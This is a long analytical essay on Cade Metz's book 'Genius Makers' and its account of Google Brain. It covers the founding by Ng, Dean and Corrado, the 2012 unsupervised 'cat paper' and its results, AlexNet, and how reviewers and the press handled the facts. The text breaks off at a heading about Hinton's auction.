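# How Cade Metz's "Genius Makers" tells the story of Google Brain, Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng

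## The book, its sources and its reviewers

*Genius Makers* is a history of deep learning by Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times. Deep learning is the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Metz tells how a few researchers kept working on it through decades when most of their field thought it was a dead end, and how Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu then competed to hire them. The book also covers Google Brain, a team that Google started in 2011 at Google X, its laboratory for long-range projects. Google merged the team with the London laboratory DeepMind in April 2023. Dutton published the book in the United States on 16 March 2021, and a British edition followed two days later.

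Four people matter most to the Google Brain story. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, started the project with Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and later worked for Baidu. Dean joined Google in 1999 and helped build the software that spreads one job over thousands of its machines. According to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026), he left in August 2026 to found a company called Discovery Loop. Corrado is a Google researcher who trained as a neuroscientist. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had championed neural networks since the 1970s and sold his three-person company to Google after an auction in December 2012.

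Metz studied English at Duke University, with some computer science on the side, and started out as a researcher and fact-checker at PC Magazine, according to Gilbey (2021), in *Genius Makers*, a review for Times Higher Education, and the profile printed with it. He covered artificial intelligence for Wired before he moved to The New York Times. In 2016, when Google Brain was five years old, he watched a DeepMind program beat a champion of the board game Go in Seoul. The match gave him the idea for a book, writes Hackford (2021), in *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, an account of a talk Metz gave for the Computer History Museum.

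### Neural networks and labels

A neural network is a program of many simple linked units whose connection strengths are learned from examples instead of set by hand. Metz's first chapter describes a good early example, the Perceptron of Frank Rosenblatt, a young Cornell professor. In July 1958 Rosenblatt fed cards into a computer at the United States Weather Bureau, each with a small square on its left or right side. At first the program could not tell left from right. After another fifty cards it identified the side correctly almost every time.

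Two years later Rosenblatt finished a purpose-built machine, the Mark I, which scanned printed letters with 400 photocells. In simplified form, each photocell produces a value, x, which is 1 for black and 0 for white, and each value has a weight, w. The machine adds up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀ and outputs "A" if the total passes a threshold. A technician then marks the output right or wrong. If the machine missed an A, the weights on the black spots go up; if it labeled another letter "A", they go down. After many examples, mistakes become rare.

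Metz describes this correction of mistakes in plain words, then offers a simpler picture in which a spot that is black more often than white on the A cards gets a high weight. This picture is easier to grasp, but it leaves out the corrections. Under it, a spot that was black in every letter would get a high weight even though it couldn't help tell the letters apart. The book's technical writing is roughly at this level, conveying the idea fairly but explaining the mechanism loosely.

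Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In a network that processes images, an early layer may respond to edges and a later one to the shapes those edges form.

Researchers now use labelled data in place of the technician's verdict in Rosenblatt's laboratory. Somebody has attached the right answer to each labelled photograph, such as the word "cat". In unsupervised learning, a network learns from data without labels and can only pick up what tends to recur in it. It may come to respond to cats without having any way to connect them with the word. Google Brain's best-known early experiment, on frames from YouTube videos, used unsupervised learning.

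### Where Google Brain comes in the book

The book has a prologue and 21 chapters in four parts: "A New Kind of Machine", "Who Owns Intelligence?", "Turmoil" and "Humans Are Underrated". The prologue is about Hinton and his auction. The first part runs from Rosenblatt to the early 2010s and includes Google Brain's beginnings. Chapter 5, "Testament", opens with a joke about Dean. In his review for the journal Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith, the computer scientist Victor Norman writes that the second part follows researchers as companies woo them away from universities and from one another. Ng's move to Baidu fits that subject.

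So the team gets a share of one of the book's four parts, and its founders, Ng, Dean and Corrado, are supporting characters. In the publisher's summary, the two researchers who "changed everything" are Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. James Fallows (2021), in *Robotic futures*, a reprint of his New York Times review, found the same two the most vivid people in the book.

Chapter 5 opens with the joke that light in a vacuum used to travel at about 35 miles an hour, until Dean "spent a weekend optimizing physics". It is one of the "Jeff Dean facts", which Google engineers modelled on internet jokes about the invincibility of the actor Chuck Norris. In another, Dean's PIN is the last four digits of pi. Kenton Varda, a Google engineer, launched an internal website for the jokes on April Fool's Day 2007, according to IT World Canada's *The truth about Google's Jeff Dean*.

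The jokes are some evidence that colleagues thought Dean exceptional, but they single him out when his best work was joint. UW CSE (2013), the University of Washington department where Dean took his doctorate, reprinted part of Slate's article on the jokes, which includes the obvious objection that people write software together. Dean wrote much of his with Sanjay Ghemawat. Hasnain's *The Friendship That Made Google Huge* quotes the New Yorker's profile of the pair, which reports that people who know both men think Ghemawat "an equal talent". Kenton Varda has since written that his one regret is having built the site around Dean alone, because it raised Dean above Ghemawat. Ghemawat replied cheerfully that he was happy not to have a website.

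Metz opens a chapter about several people's work with a joke about the legend of Jeff Dean, before introducing him as an engineer. Metz did not make up the legend, and an epigraph is not an argument. Still, alongside chapter titles like "Genesis", "Testament" and "Religion", the joke suggests that Metz presents Dean as a figure of awe.

### How Metz gathered the story

The usual figure for the reporting behind the book is 400 interviews. Calum Chace, in *Cade Metz*, counts about 400 over eight years of work for Wired and the Times, plus another 100 for the book itself. Gilbey gives "more than 400" interviews over eight years. John Thornhill, in his Financial Times review, *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, writes that Metz talked to more than 400 people. That is probably a slip, since Metz interviewed the same people repeatedly. Eight years before publication is 2013, so most of the interviews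 took place after Google Brain's founding and after the auction.

Metz described his reporting on Gradient Dissent's *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, a 2021 podcast. He often could not reach employees of large companies at first, so he would get a story from someone else, take it to the person he had wanted to talk to, and ask what they could add. Some refused to confirm a detail until he had it from another source. He pieced together the auction of Hinton's company this way over months, "maybe even years", and the price was among the hardest facts to establish. The host, Lukas Biewald, said the auction was the only anecdote in the book he did not quite believe. Metz answered that it was "100% true" and that he had heard it from many people who took part.

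This is careful journalism, and it is enough to establish some facts. If several people on different sides of a sale agree that it took place and on the price, a reader can believe them. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what someone said in a meeting or whose idea a project was. Someone who hears another person's account before giving their own is agreeing with that account as much as remembering the event, and colleagues who have told each other the same story for years are not independent witnesses.

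Honest people also get details wrong, even about their own work. Varda remembers launching his joke site on 1 April 2008, "give or take a year", and says it was probably a Sunday. But 1 April fell on a Sunday in 2007 and a Tuesday in 2008, so he remembered the day of the week correctly and got the year wrong.

Metz's older material is easier to check. His account of Rosenblatt draws on 1958 articles in the New York Times and the New Yorker and on a book Rosenblatt published in 1962, all of which anyone can look up. No reporter was in the room when Google's engineers first discussed a deep learning project, so an account of a scene like that depends on what the participants remember. The book has thirty pages of notes at the back, but a note that cites an interview can show little more than that the interview took place.

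Metz said on the podcast that companies are good at "producing and driving narratives", and that some of the published stories about who did what in this field came from the companies and are not accurate. He clearly knew to be wary of such stories, but they are hard to guard against when writing about a Google team, since nearly everyone who saw its first months worked for Google.

### What the reviewers made of it

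Most reviewers liked the book a good deal. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star and called it a must-read. Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, expects historians to treat the interviews as "a seam of pure gold". Norman, also a computer scientist, found the back-office stories fascinating but was worried by how little some of the researchers seemed to care about the harm their work might do. Fallows, reviewing the book for the newspaper where Metz is a reporter, was respectful and noted that the technical debates serve as background to the profiles and the corporate drama.

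The reviewers' complaints are about depth and have little to do with the Google Brain episodes. Thornhill praised the "meticulous research" but objected that Metz mentions the most contentious matters without exploring them: the shortage of women and black researchers, the energy that large models consume, and the ambition to build machines as capable as people. Chace found the book charming but wanted more explanation of how the technology works and a verdict from Metz on how far it has really come.

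Craig S. Smith's complaint in the Washington Post does apply to them. "People are left out, and contributions are overlooked," he wrote, in a review excerpted on Book Marks, a site that collects criticism. He added that this would bother only readers who already knew the outlines of the story, and the rest of his review is warm. An advance reader on NetGalley, where publishers hand out early copies, found the number of names daunting. They can both be right, because a newcomer may struggle to follow a cast that still leaves out people whom those who were there would expect to see.

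In his acknowledgments, which Norman quotes, Metz writes that the book is "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it", and that he was lucky to find them so interesting, so eloquent and so different from one another. On the podcast he said that his aim was "not to judge". He was pleased that Biewald had read the ending as doubtful about human-level machines while an early trade reviewer had read it as a case for them. This is a complete defence against the charge that he gives no verdict, but only half a defence against Smith's charge. Eloquence is a good reason to include someone in a story, but it has little to do with how much they contributed, and a quiet engineer who wrote a crucial piece of software may not appear. Anyone who wants to know who built Google Brain needs to consult the author lists of its papers as well as the book.

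The reviews don't verify the book's facts either. Gilbey had interviewed at least four of the people in the book, recognised them in Metz's portraits, and concluded that the wider narrative was likely to be as accurate. But capturing people's temperaments is weak evidence of getting events right. Biewald, who was at Stanford's AI laboratory in 2003 and 2004, thought the technical and business details "remarkably accurate", which counts for more, though he too was judging by what seemed true to him. *AI's humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021), the Los Angeles Times review, called the book excellent but credited a 2012 paper on a system that learned to recognise cats to Hinton and Yann LeCun. The famous cat paper of that year, which reported Google Brain's best-known result, was by Quoc Le, Ng, Dean, Corrado and others at Google and Stanford.

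The researcher most likely to object to a history like this is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer who has argued for years that others get the credit for his work and that of earlier scientists. On the podcast, Metz called him the "classic example" of someone who has been written out and said he felt for him; Biewald thought Schmidhuber did not come across well in the book. Schmidhuber's *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* does not address Metz's book. It attacks the Association for Computing Machinery over its 2018 Turing Award to Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio and the lecture it published in 2021. No researcher appears to have published an objection to Metz's Google Brain chapters, but this is mildly reassuring at best, because he interviewed most of the people best placed to object.

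## The founding of Google Brain

In early 2011 Jeff Dean ran into Andrew Ng, a consultant at Google, in a shared kitchen on the company's Mountain View campus. Ng told him about Project Marvin, a neural network experiment that Google X was funding and that already had some promising results. Dean gave it his "20 percent", the share of working hours that Google expected its employees to spend outside their main job. He soon suggested bringing in Greg Corrado. In late spring Quoc Le, one of Ng's best graduate students at Stanford, became the first intern, and by then some engineers were calling the project Google Brain.

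*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) gave this sequence of events in the New York Times Magazine more than four years before Metz's book came out. Metz covers the team's beginnings in the first part of *Genius Makers*, but the best-known piece of the book starts later. That piece, published in Wired as *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), opens with Hinton's journey to Lake Tahoe in December 2012. In it, Metz introduces Dean as "Google's most revered engineer", compares the auction to a starting gun, and doesn't mention Google Brain. Google had by then been funding its own neural network team for nearly two years, but a reader who first meets the company in that scene could take it for a newcomer buying its way into the field.

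### The pitch and the kitchen

Ng's version starts earlier and doesn't mention the kitchen. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave much of the credit to Adam Coates, a member of his group at Stanford. Coates had trained learning algorithms of different sizes and plotted their accuracy against their size, and accuracy rose as the algorithms got larger. Ng said that this one chart gave him the conviction to pitch a project at Google with Sebastian Thrun.

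Thrun had run Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory before Ng did. He joined Google in 2007, according to Acquired's *Google* (2025), a podcast episode by Ben Gilbert and David Rosenthal on the company's history in AI. He then persuaded Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to hire more professors part-time and let them keep their university posts. Ng joined on those terms, working one day a week, around the time Thrun, Page and Brin were setting up Google X.

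The two stories fit together well. Ng's pitch led to the project, and Dean joined after Ng told him about it in the kitchen. Google X must have agreed to pay before Dean joined, since in Lewis-Kraus's account Ng describes work that was already under way.

In Rosenthal's version, Ng and Dean run into each other some time in 2010 or 2011. Dean talks about Google's language models and Hinton's research, Ng talks about his work at Stanford, and they decide to build a very large neural network on Google's machines. This version doesn't include Project Marvin, and the idea comes out of the conversation. The two accounts conflict on the order of events, and Lewis-Kraus's is more likely to be right. Lewis-Kraus wrote five years after the meeting, while Rosenthal spoke fourteen years after it, and Lewis-Kraus's order agrees with Ng's memory of a pitch. Ng does have a stake in that memory, because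 it makes the project his before it was Dean's. Gilbert and Rosenthal also spoke to Dean and Thrun for the episode, so their version may be how one of those two remembers it. It is just as possible that the hosts simplified the story to fit twenty-five years of the company's history into one recording.

Google kitchens appear in other stories like this one. In the same episode, Rosenthal traces the company's early language models to a lunch in one around the end of 2000, when the engineer Georges Harik made a remark about data compression that set his colleague Noam Shazeer to work. Google's engineers do eat and talk in the kitchens, so the repeated setting is no reason to doubt that Dean met Ng in one. But a chance meeting is a better story than a funding request, and it makes the project sound more accidental than it was, because Ng was in the building under Thrun's policy of bringing in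 people like him.

Neural networks weren't new to Google either. Gilbert mentions two earlier attempts to run large ones on the company's machines, Brains on Borg (Borg is the software Google uses to run its computing jobs) and Cortex. Neither really worked, and they left some doubt among Google's researchers about whether a third would.

### What each of them brought

Ng bet that larger neural networks would perform better. Coates's results came from a few ordinary processors, all the group had at Stanford, and Ng wanted to know what would happen with far more. The chart supported his bet, but only over the range of sizes that Coates could test. Several senior people in machine learning, whom Ng describes as well-meaning friends, told him that he should design cleverer networks and that pursuing size was a bad career move. Their advice was typical of the time. Metz writes in the extract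 that researchers who still worked on neural networks often left the term out of their papers to avoid putting off other scientists.

He also brought a belief in unsupervised learning, and this turned out less well. Ng traces it to a lunch with Hinton at a conference in about 2005, when Hinton sketched an argument on a napkin. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. Suppose that each one stores a single bit, the smallest unit of information. A person lives for something like 10⁹ seconds, which is about thirty years, so to set all the connections the brain would have to take in

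10¹⁴ bits ÷ 10⁹ seconds = 10⁵ bits per second.

No parent gives a child 100,000 bits of labels every second, so most of what people know must come from looking and listening without anyone supplying the answers.

Ng found this compelling at the time and now calls it crude and problematic. The argument assumes that experience has to fill the brain's capacity, but many of the connections may store nothing useful or may owe their strength to genes. It is also about children, so it gives little evidence about which method would work best on the computers of 2011. In the interview, Ng said his side was wrong to emphasize unsupervised learning early on and right to emphasize scale. Google Brain began with both emphases, which is why its first famous experiment trained a huge network on unlabelled frames from YouTube.

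Dean knew how to make thousands of machines work on one problem. Rosenthal's best example is from about 2007, when Franz Och, the chief architect of Google Translate, had built a language model that won a government-sponsored translation contest. The model drew on two trillion words of text and took twelve hours to translate a sentence. That was fast enough for the contest, which gave entrants from Monday to Friday, but far too slow for a product. Dean spent a few months with Och's team and reworked the program so that it handled the words of a sentence at the same time instead of one after another, with different machines taking different pieces. The average time fell to 100 milliseconds, more than 400,000 times faster.

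Training a neural network is harder to divide among machines, because each correction to the weights depends on the corrections before it. One way is to give every machine a copy of the network and a different share of the examples, and then pool the machines' corrections. Another is to split the network itself, so that each machine holds some of the units and passes its results to the others. The software Dean later built for Google Brain did both.

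Dean had already worked on this problem in his 1990 undergraduate thesis at the University of Minnesota, which was about spreading the training of neural networks over many processors. In *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025), a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, the moderator, investor Jordan Jacobs, presents the thesis as work done long before the world was paying attention. Lewis-Kraus is more careful, and points out that 1990 fell in one of the brief periods when neural networks were respectable. Dean then spent most of the next two decades on other things. The thesis helps explain why he quickly saw the point of what Ng told him, but his years of building Google's own systems were probably more useful to the project.

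Corrado's contribution is the least clear. When Lewis-Kraus describes Dean's suggestion, he mentions Corrado's background in neuroscience, which made some sense for a project whose networks were loosely modelled on the brain. But Corrado was not an expert in neural networks. His graduate school teachers had covered them briefly, as a historical curiosity, and he joked to Lewis-Kraus that it was good he had been paying attention that day. His training was most obviously relevant when the team began comparing single units in its network with neurons in the brain.

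Le had experience training the networks themselves. He had come to Stanford in 2007 to study under Ng, and Coates's chart had impressed him as much as it had Ng. When Google announced the YouTube experiments in 2012, it identified him as their leader.

### Who counts as a founder

Rosenthal writes that Ng, Dean and Corrado launched the project together. Other accounts name only Ng and Dean, or only Ng and Corrado. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) calls Le a co-founder, though Lewis-Kraus writes that he arrived as an intern after the other three. *Brain*, the X laboratory's own page about the project, names no founders and credits "the Brain team". X's notes for an interview with Dean, The Moonshot Podcast's *Deep Dive* (2025), describe it as a conversation about the origin of his "pioneering work scaling neural networks".

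Much of this disagreement is about what "founder" means. If it means someone who proposed the project and got the money for it, the founders were Ng and Thrun, though none of these accounts lists Thrun. If it means someone who helped turn a small experiment into a working team, they were Ng, Dean and Corrado. The second meaning is closer to how people use the word about companies, where a founder is often someone who joined in the first few months. It also makes Dean hard to leave out, because Ng had gone to Google for far more computing power than Stanford could give him, and Dean was the person who could make Google's machines train a single network. The lists that omit Dean may do so because he worked on the project only part-time at first.

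Le could fairly be called a founding member, though his case is borderline. He did more of the early research than the title of intern suggests, but he joined a project that already had a name, a budget and three senior people.

X, Lewis-Kraus and Rosenthal all date the start of the team's work to 2011, and Le remembers starting his internship in about April of that year. Ng's pitch must have come a little earlier, perhaps in 2010, if Project Marvin had results to show by the time he met Dean. Someone could mistake 2012 for the founding year because Google announced the YouTube experiment that summer, when most people first heard of the team, and late that year the project "graduated", as X puts it, from the laboratory into Google proper.

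### Which Marvin?

Lewis-Kraus writes that Project Marvin was named after Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. If so, the choice was odd, or perhaps deliberately ironic. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of machines like Frank Rosenblatt's, and many researchers blame it for turning the field away from neural networks.

A small example shows the sort of limit they had in mind. Suppose a machine looks at two spots on a card and should answer yes when exactly one is black. Each spot's weight has to be big enough to pass the threshold alone. When both spots are black, the two weights add up to even more, so the machine wrongly answers yes, and no choice of weights will fix this. A network with another layer can solve the problem, and Ng wanted to build networks with many layers.

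iNFOnews' *Andrew Ng hates paranoid androids, and other fun facts* offers a different Marvin. This short news item, which quotes Ng, describes the name as "a possible reference" to the gloomy robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has a brain the size of a planet and nothing worthwhile to do with it. Ng disliked the association with "this very depressed robot", he told the reporter, and changed the name to Google Brain.

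The robot would suit a project to build an enormous network. But the item gives the name's origin only tentatively, and Ng's remark is about what the name brought to mind, so he could have said the same if somebody had chosen it in honour of Minsky and everyone who heard it thought of the robot. Lewis-Kraus is definite, and he had interviewed people on the team. Minsky is the better guess, though neither article quotes the person who picked the name.

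They also differ slightly on who replaced the earlier name. Ng takes the credit in the news item, while Lewis-Kraus writes that some Google engineers were using the new name by late spring 2011. Ng may well have suggested it before the engineers picked it up.

### What became of the team

Ng had left for Baidu by the time Lewis-Kraus visited in 2016, and Dean led the team in practice if not in title. The team had grown from one or two people to more than a hundred. That November, Google moved much of Translate's traffic to a neural network that the team had pushed for and helped build. Translation quality improved overnight about as much as it had over the old system's entire life. In 2017 the team's researchers helped invent the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Google published the design, and its competitors built on it. At NeurIPS in 2025, Hinton asked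 Dean whether Google regretted publishing it, and Dean said no.

Google Brain merged in 2023 with DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. The combined organisation took the name Google DeepMind, and Hassabis became its chief executive. He gave up that post on 5 August 2026 to become chairman, and the news of Dean's departure came the same day.

Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to Fortune (2026). His co-founders are Le, Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's long-standing programming partner, and Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google DeepMind. The company is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. According to Axios, Dean told The New York Times, Metz's newspaper, that the company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Google's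 parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor and will supply the cloud computing.

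## The cat paper

The timeline in *Genius Makers* gives Google Brain's most famous early experiment one line, under 2012: "Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean, and Greg Corrado publish the Cat Paper." *Geoffrey Hinton*, a web page that collects passages about Hinton from many books, reprints the entry. The paper has eight authors, and the three Metz names are listed last. Quoc Le is listed first, followed by four of his colleagues at Google, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Rajat Monga, Matthieu Devin and Kai Chen. According to Lewis-Kraus, Le developed the experiment out of his dissertation work. Computer scientists usually put the person who did most of the work first. A timeline has to be brief, but this one omits Le, who led the research.

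The entry doesn't describe the result, and the nickname is a little misleading because the paper is mostly about human faces. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without anyone telling it which images contained one. They tried cats and human bodies afterwards because both are common on YouTube. The first version of the paper came out in December 2011, and the team presented it at a conference in Edinburgh the following June.

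The interest in faces came from neuroscience. Some researchers suspect that the brain has "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one kind of thing or even to one person. If a network could develop a unit like that from unlabelled images, a baby could in principle learn to group faces just by seeing a lot of them.

### How the network learned

Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million randomly chosen YouTube videos. The frames were unlabelled colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, and they trained the network to reconstruct them. Lewis-Kraus compares this to writing a summary, because the network discards some of the image and then has to rebuild the whole from what it kept. The training program compares the rebuilt image with the original and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer, so the original serves as the label.

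For each image x, training tries to make this quantity small:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The weights in W₁ turn the image into a summary, and those in W₂ turn the summary back into an image. The first term is the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original. A network with enough units could reduce this term to zero by copying every pixel, so the second term adds a penalty for activity. Each Hⱼ picks out a group of units, and the total is lowest when only a few groups respond strongly to any one image. A unit that responds to a common pattern is worth its penalty because it describes many pixels at once. The constant λ, which the researchers set to 0.1, balances the two terms, and ε is a small constant.

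The network does this in three stages, each with three layers. A unit in a stage's first layer takes input from only a patch of 18 by 18 points. A unit in the second layer combines the outputs of a small neighbourhood of first-layer units by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If two neighbours output 3 and 0, the result is √(3² + 0²) = 3, and it is still 3 if the pattern shifts slightly and they output 0 and 3. The third layer evens out local differences in brightness and contrast. Units in the later stages can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

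The whole network had a billion weights, while other large networks of the time had about 10 million. The team trained it with its own software, DistBelief, which spread each copy of the network over 169 machines. Because each unit took input from only a small patch, the machines exchanged relatively little data. Five copies ran at once, each on a fifth of the frames. Each copy fetched the current weights from a central group of servers, worked through 100 images and sent back its corrections without waiting for the other four.

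This meant a slow machine held up only its own copy. But the other copies could change the weights in the meantime, so a correction could be slightly out of date when it arrived. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each. A single core would have needed about 130 years. Later in 2012, *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) presented DistBelief as a general tool for training very large networks. DistBelief became the forerunner of TensorFlow, Google's later machine-learning software.

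### Finding the cat unit

After training, the researchers had an enormous number of units and didn't know what each one responded to. They still needed labels to find a unit that responded to faces. They assembled 37,000 test images, made up of 13,026 faces and random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recorded every unit's output for these images and tried 20 thresholds for each unit, counting any output above the threshold as a face. They reported the unit and threshold that gave the most correct answers. They repeated the search with 10,000 cat faces among 18,409 other pictures, and again with human bodies.

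Only about a third of the images in each test showed the thing in question, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 64.8% of the time.

| | Always "no" | Best unit before training | Best simple filter | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Cats | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.8% |

The simple filter is a patch cut from a training image and compared directly with each test image; the researchers kept the best of 100,000. (The paper's figures disagree slightly with one another. The cat unit, for example, scores 74.8% in one place and 74.6% in another.)

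The test for cats had 28,409 images, 10,000 of which showed cats. Always answering "no" would get the other 18,409 right. The best unit was right on 74.8% of the images, or about 21,250. That is roughly 2,840 more than always answering "no", but it still leaves about 7,160 mistakes. The unit had clearly learned something about cats, but it wasn't accurate enough to rely on for finding them.

The researchers chose the best of a great many units using the same images they scored it on, so part of its score could be luck. When they searched an untrained network with random weights in the same way, its best cat unit reached only 66.0%. Luck therefore explains about one of the ten points. They also removed every training frame in which a standard face detector found a face, and trained the network again. The best face unit then fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, so its ability had come from seeing faces.

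They also calculated which image would make the cat unit respond most strongly, and got a ghostly cat's face. That picture did much to make the experiment famous.

### The result that used labels

The paper ends with a second experiment, on ImageNet's 22,000 categories of object. Le and colleagues started with a network that had already learned from unlabelled images, this time from ImageNet as well as YouTube. They added an output for each category and trained the whole network on labelled photographs. It named the right category for 15.8% of new images, against 9.3% for the best earlier system:

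(15.8 − 9.3) ÷ 9.3 ≈ 0.70, an improvement of 70%.

This score was impressive, because random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time, but the network was still wrong on more than four images in five.

The researchers also trained the same network from random weights, using only the labelled photographs, and it reached 13.6%. So 4.3 of the 6.5 points of improvement, about two-thirds, did not come from unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning helped more on an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, where the network scored 16.1% without the unlabelled images, just short of the previous record of 16.7%, and 19.2% with them.

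### What the newspapers made of it

Markoff (2012) introduced the experiment to New York Times readers in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*. He reported that the network had taught itself to recognise cats and had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier systems on a list of 20,000 items. The true improvement was 70%, and Markoff didn't mention that this part of the work used labels. Datamation's summary of his article merged the two experiments, saying that the network had taught itself to recognise cats "and 19,999 other items". Dean and Ng (2012) were more careful in Google's own announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, explaining that they had used unlabelled data to supplement a smaller set of labelled data.

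Smaller errors spread too. Markoff's headline and Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* both mistook 16,000 processor cores for 16,000 computers. Dean and Ng wrote that they showed the network YouTube "for a week", but the paper reports three days. The strangest error is on X's page about the project, which describes the team feeding the network "images of cats" from YouTube. The result would have been much less interesting if the team had selected cat images beforehand.

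Dean correctly told Markoff that nobody had told the network during training that an image was a cat. He added, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Even with the "basically", this is too generous. The test used cat faces, and Dean himself guessed that other units responded to cats seen from the side. The other pictures in the test were random, so a good score doesn't show that the unit could tell a cat from a fox or a small dog. People, not the network, used labelled images to find the unit, set its threshold and name it. Some units had no obvious name. Lewis-Kraus mentions that the network responded strongly to one pattern that looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat.

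A more accurate headline would be that one unit in a very large network trained without labels came to respond more to cat faces than to most other things. This was still new, because earlier networks trained without labels had mostly learned to detect edges and blobs.

### AlexNet

Ng was more cautious than Dean in June 2012. He told Markoff it would be fantastic if running existing algorithms on a larger scale were enough, but his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". He was right, and a better algorithm appeared within months.

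That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the annual ImageNet contest with a network called AlexNet. They soon sold the company based on it to Google. AlexNet had 60 million weights, about a seventeenth as many as Google's network. It learned from more than a million labelled photographs and trained for about a week on two graphics chips. These chips can do many simple calculations at once, and video games had made them cheap.

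AlexNet's design was also different. It was a convolutional network, which uses the same weights to detect a feature, such as an edge, everywhere in the image, and so needs far fewer weights. Le and colleagues had deliberately given each location its own weights, which they thought was closer to biology and coped better with changes other than a shift in position. Hinton didn't invent convolution or claim to have done so. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, which *Geoffrey Hinton* excerpts, he said that his students had mainly used techniques from Yann LeCun's laboratory, with a few of their own, and had almost halved the error rate of the best vision systems.

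AlexNet's creators trained a slightly deeper version of it on the older ImageNet set, which had about 10,000 categories. This version was right 32.6% of the time with a single guess, compared with 19.2% for Google's network. That is a fairer comparison than the one between AlexNet's contest score, about 84%, and Google's 15.8%, because the contest had only 1,000 categories and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

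Metz makes the importance of this work clear. A review on the site Mal Warwick on Books quotes his line that Hinton and his students "changed the way machines saw". Hinton's view of Google's approach is less clear. A translated article on Coinlive has him saying that the Google team "ran the wrong neural network and used the wrong computing power". The article lists a book by Metz among its sources but doesn't cite it for this remark. It is also careless with details, giving AlexNet four graphics chips in some places and two in another. This is too little evidence to credit the quotation to *Genius Makers*. The criticism would have been fair, since AlexNet did better with a different design and different chips.

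### Dean's lesson

In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), a public conversation, Dean recalled the experiment as a lesson about scale. He said the team used 16,000 cores because that was what Google had in its data centres, and that the good results "cemented" their belief that larger networks would work better. Their motto was "bigger model, more data, better results". He remembered the network as 60 times larger than any other. By the paper's figures, a billion weights against about 10 million, it was nearer 100 times larger, and the chapter list for his interview on The Moonshot Podcast also gives 100. He may have been comparing it with a different network.

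Another Google employee drew the same lesson in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the week of the Edinburgh conference. The post says that computing power was now the main limit on machine learning. A footnote adds that the field still needed better algorithms, and mentions a talk Hinton had given the day before about "dropout", a technique AlexNet used that switches off random units during training.

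The paper is weak evidence for the motto. Le and colleagues gave some older methods the same 1,000 machines for three days, and the best of those methods scored 68.5% on cats, so computing power alone did not produce the new network's 74.8%. They also varied the number of units covering each part of the image, and accuracy on faces barely changed. Adam Coates's chart of accuracy against size was a better test of Ng's bet. Dean's lesson has held up well, but mostly because of later results from larger networks.

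The experiment also led Le to think that a network that could summarise a photograph might be able to summarise a sentence, and he spent much of the next two years on the problem. Learning from unlabelled data later returned on a huge scale in language models, which train mainly by predicting the next word in existing text. The text supplies the right answer, as the video frame did for Le's network.

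## How Google hired Hinton and Baidu hired Ng

When newspapers covered the cat paper in June 2012, Ng was already working on Coursera, a company that offers university courses online. He founded it that year with his colleague Daphne Koller, after about 100,000 people signed up in autumn 2011 for a free online version of his Stanford course on machine learning. As he left Google Brain, he recommended that Google bring in Hinton.

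Hinton, a 64-year-old professor, came for the summer as an intern. He said in a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh that he had been working on neural networks since 1972, when he became a graduate student there. The post was junior only in name, and it suited him because he meant to be back in Toronto for the autumn term. It also gave Google's engineers a few months with the field's best-known advocate.

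Hinton was an intern at Google before he had a company to sell, and Google later became one of the bidders for that company. He and Dean talked about the internship at NeurIPS in December 2025. In his introduction to the recording, Jacobs describes Hinton as a "64-year-old intern" under Dean's supervision, but mentions this after the sale of the company, so a reader could easily get the order wrong. Hinton turned 65 on 6 December 2012, during the conference where he held the auction, so the internship must have come first. Metz's book can cause the same confusion, because it puts the auction in the prologue and everything that led up to it later.

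### The auction at Lake Tahoe

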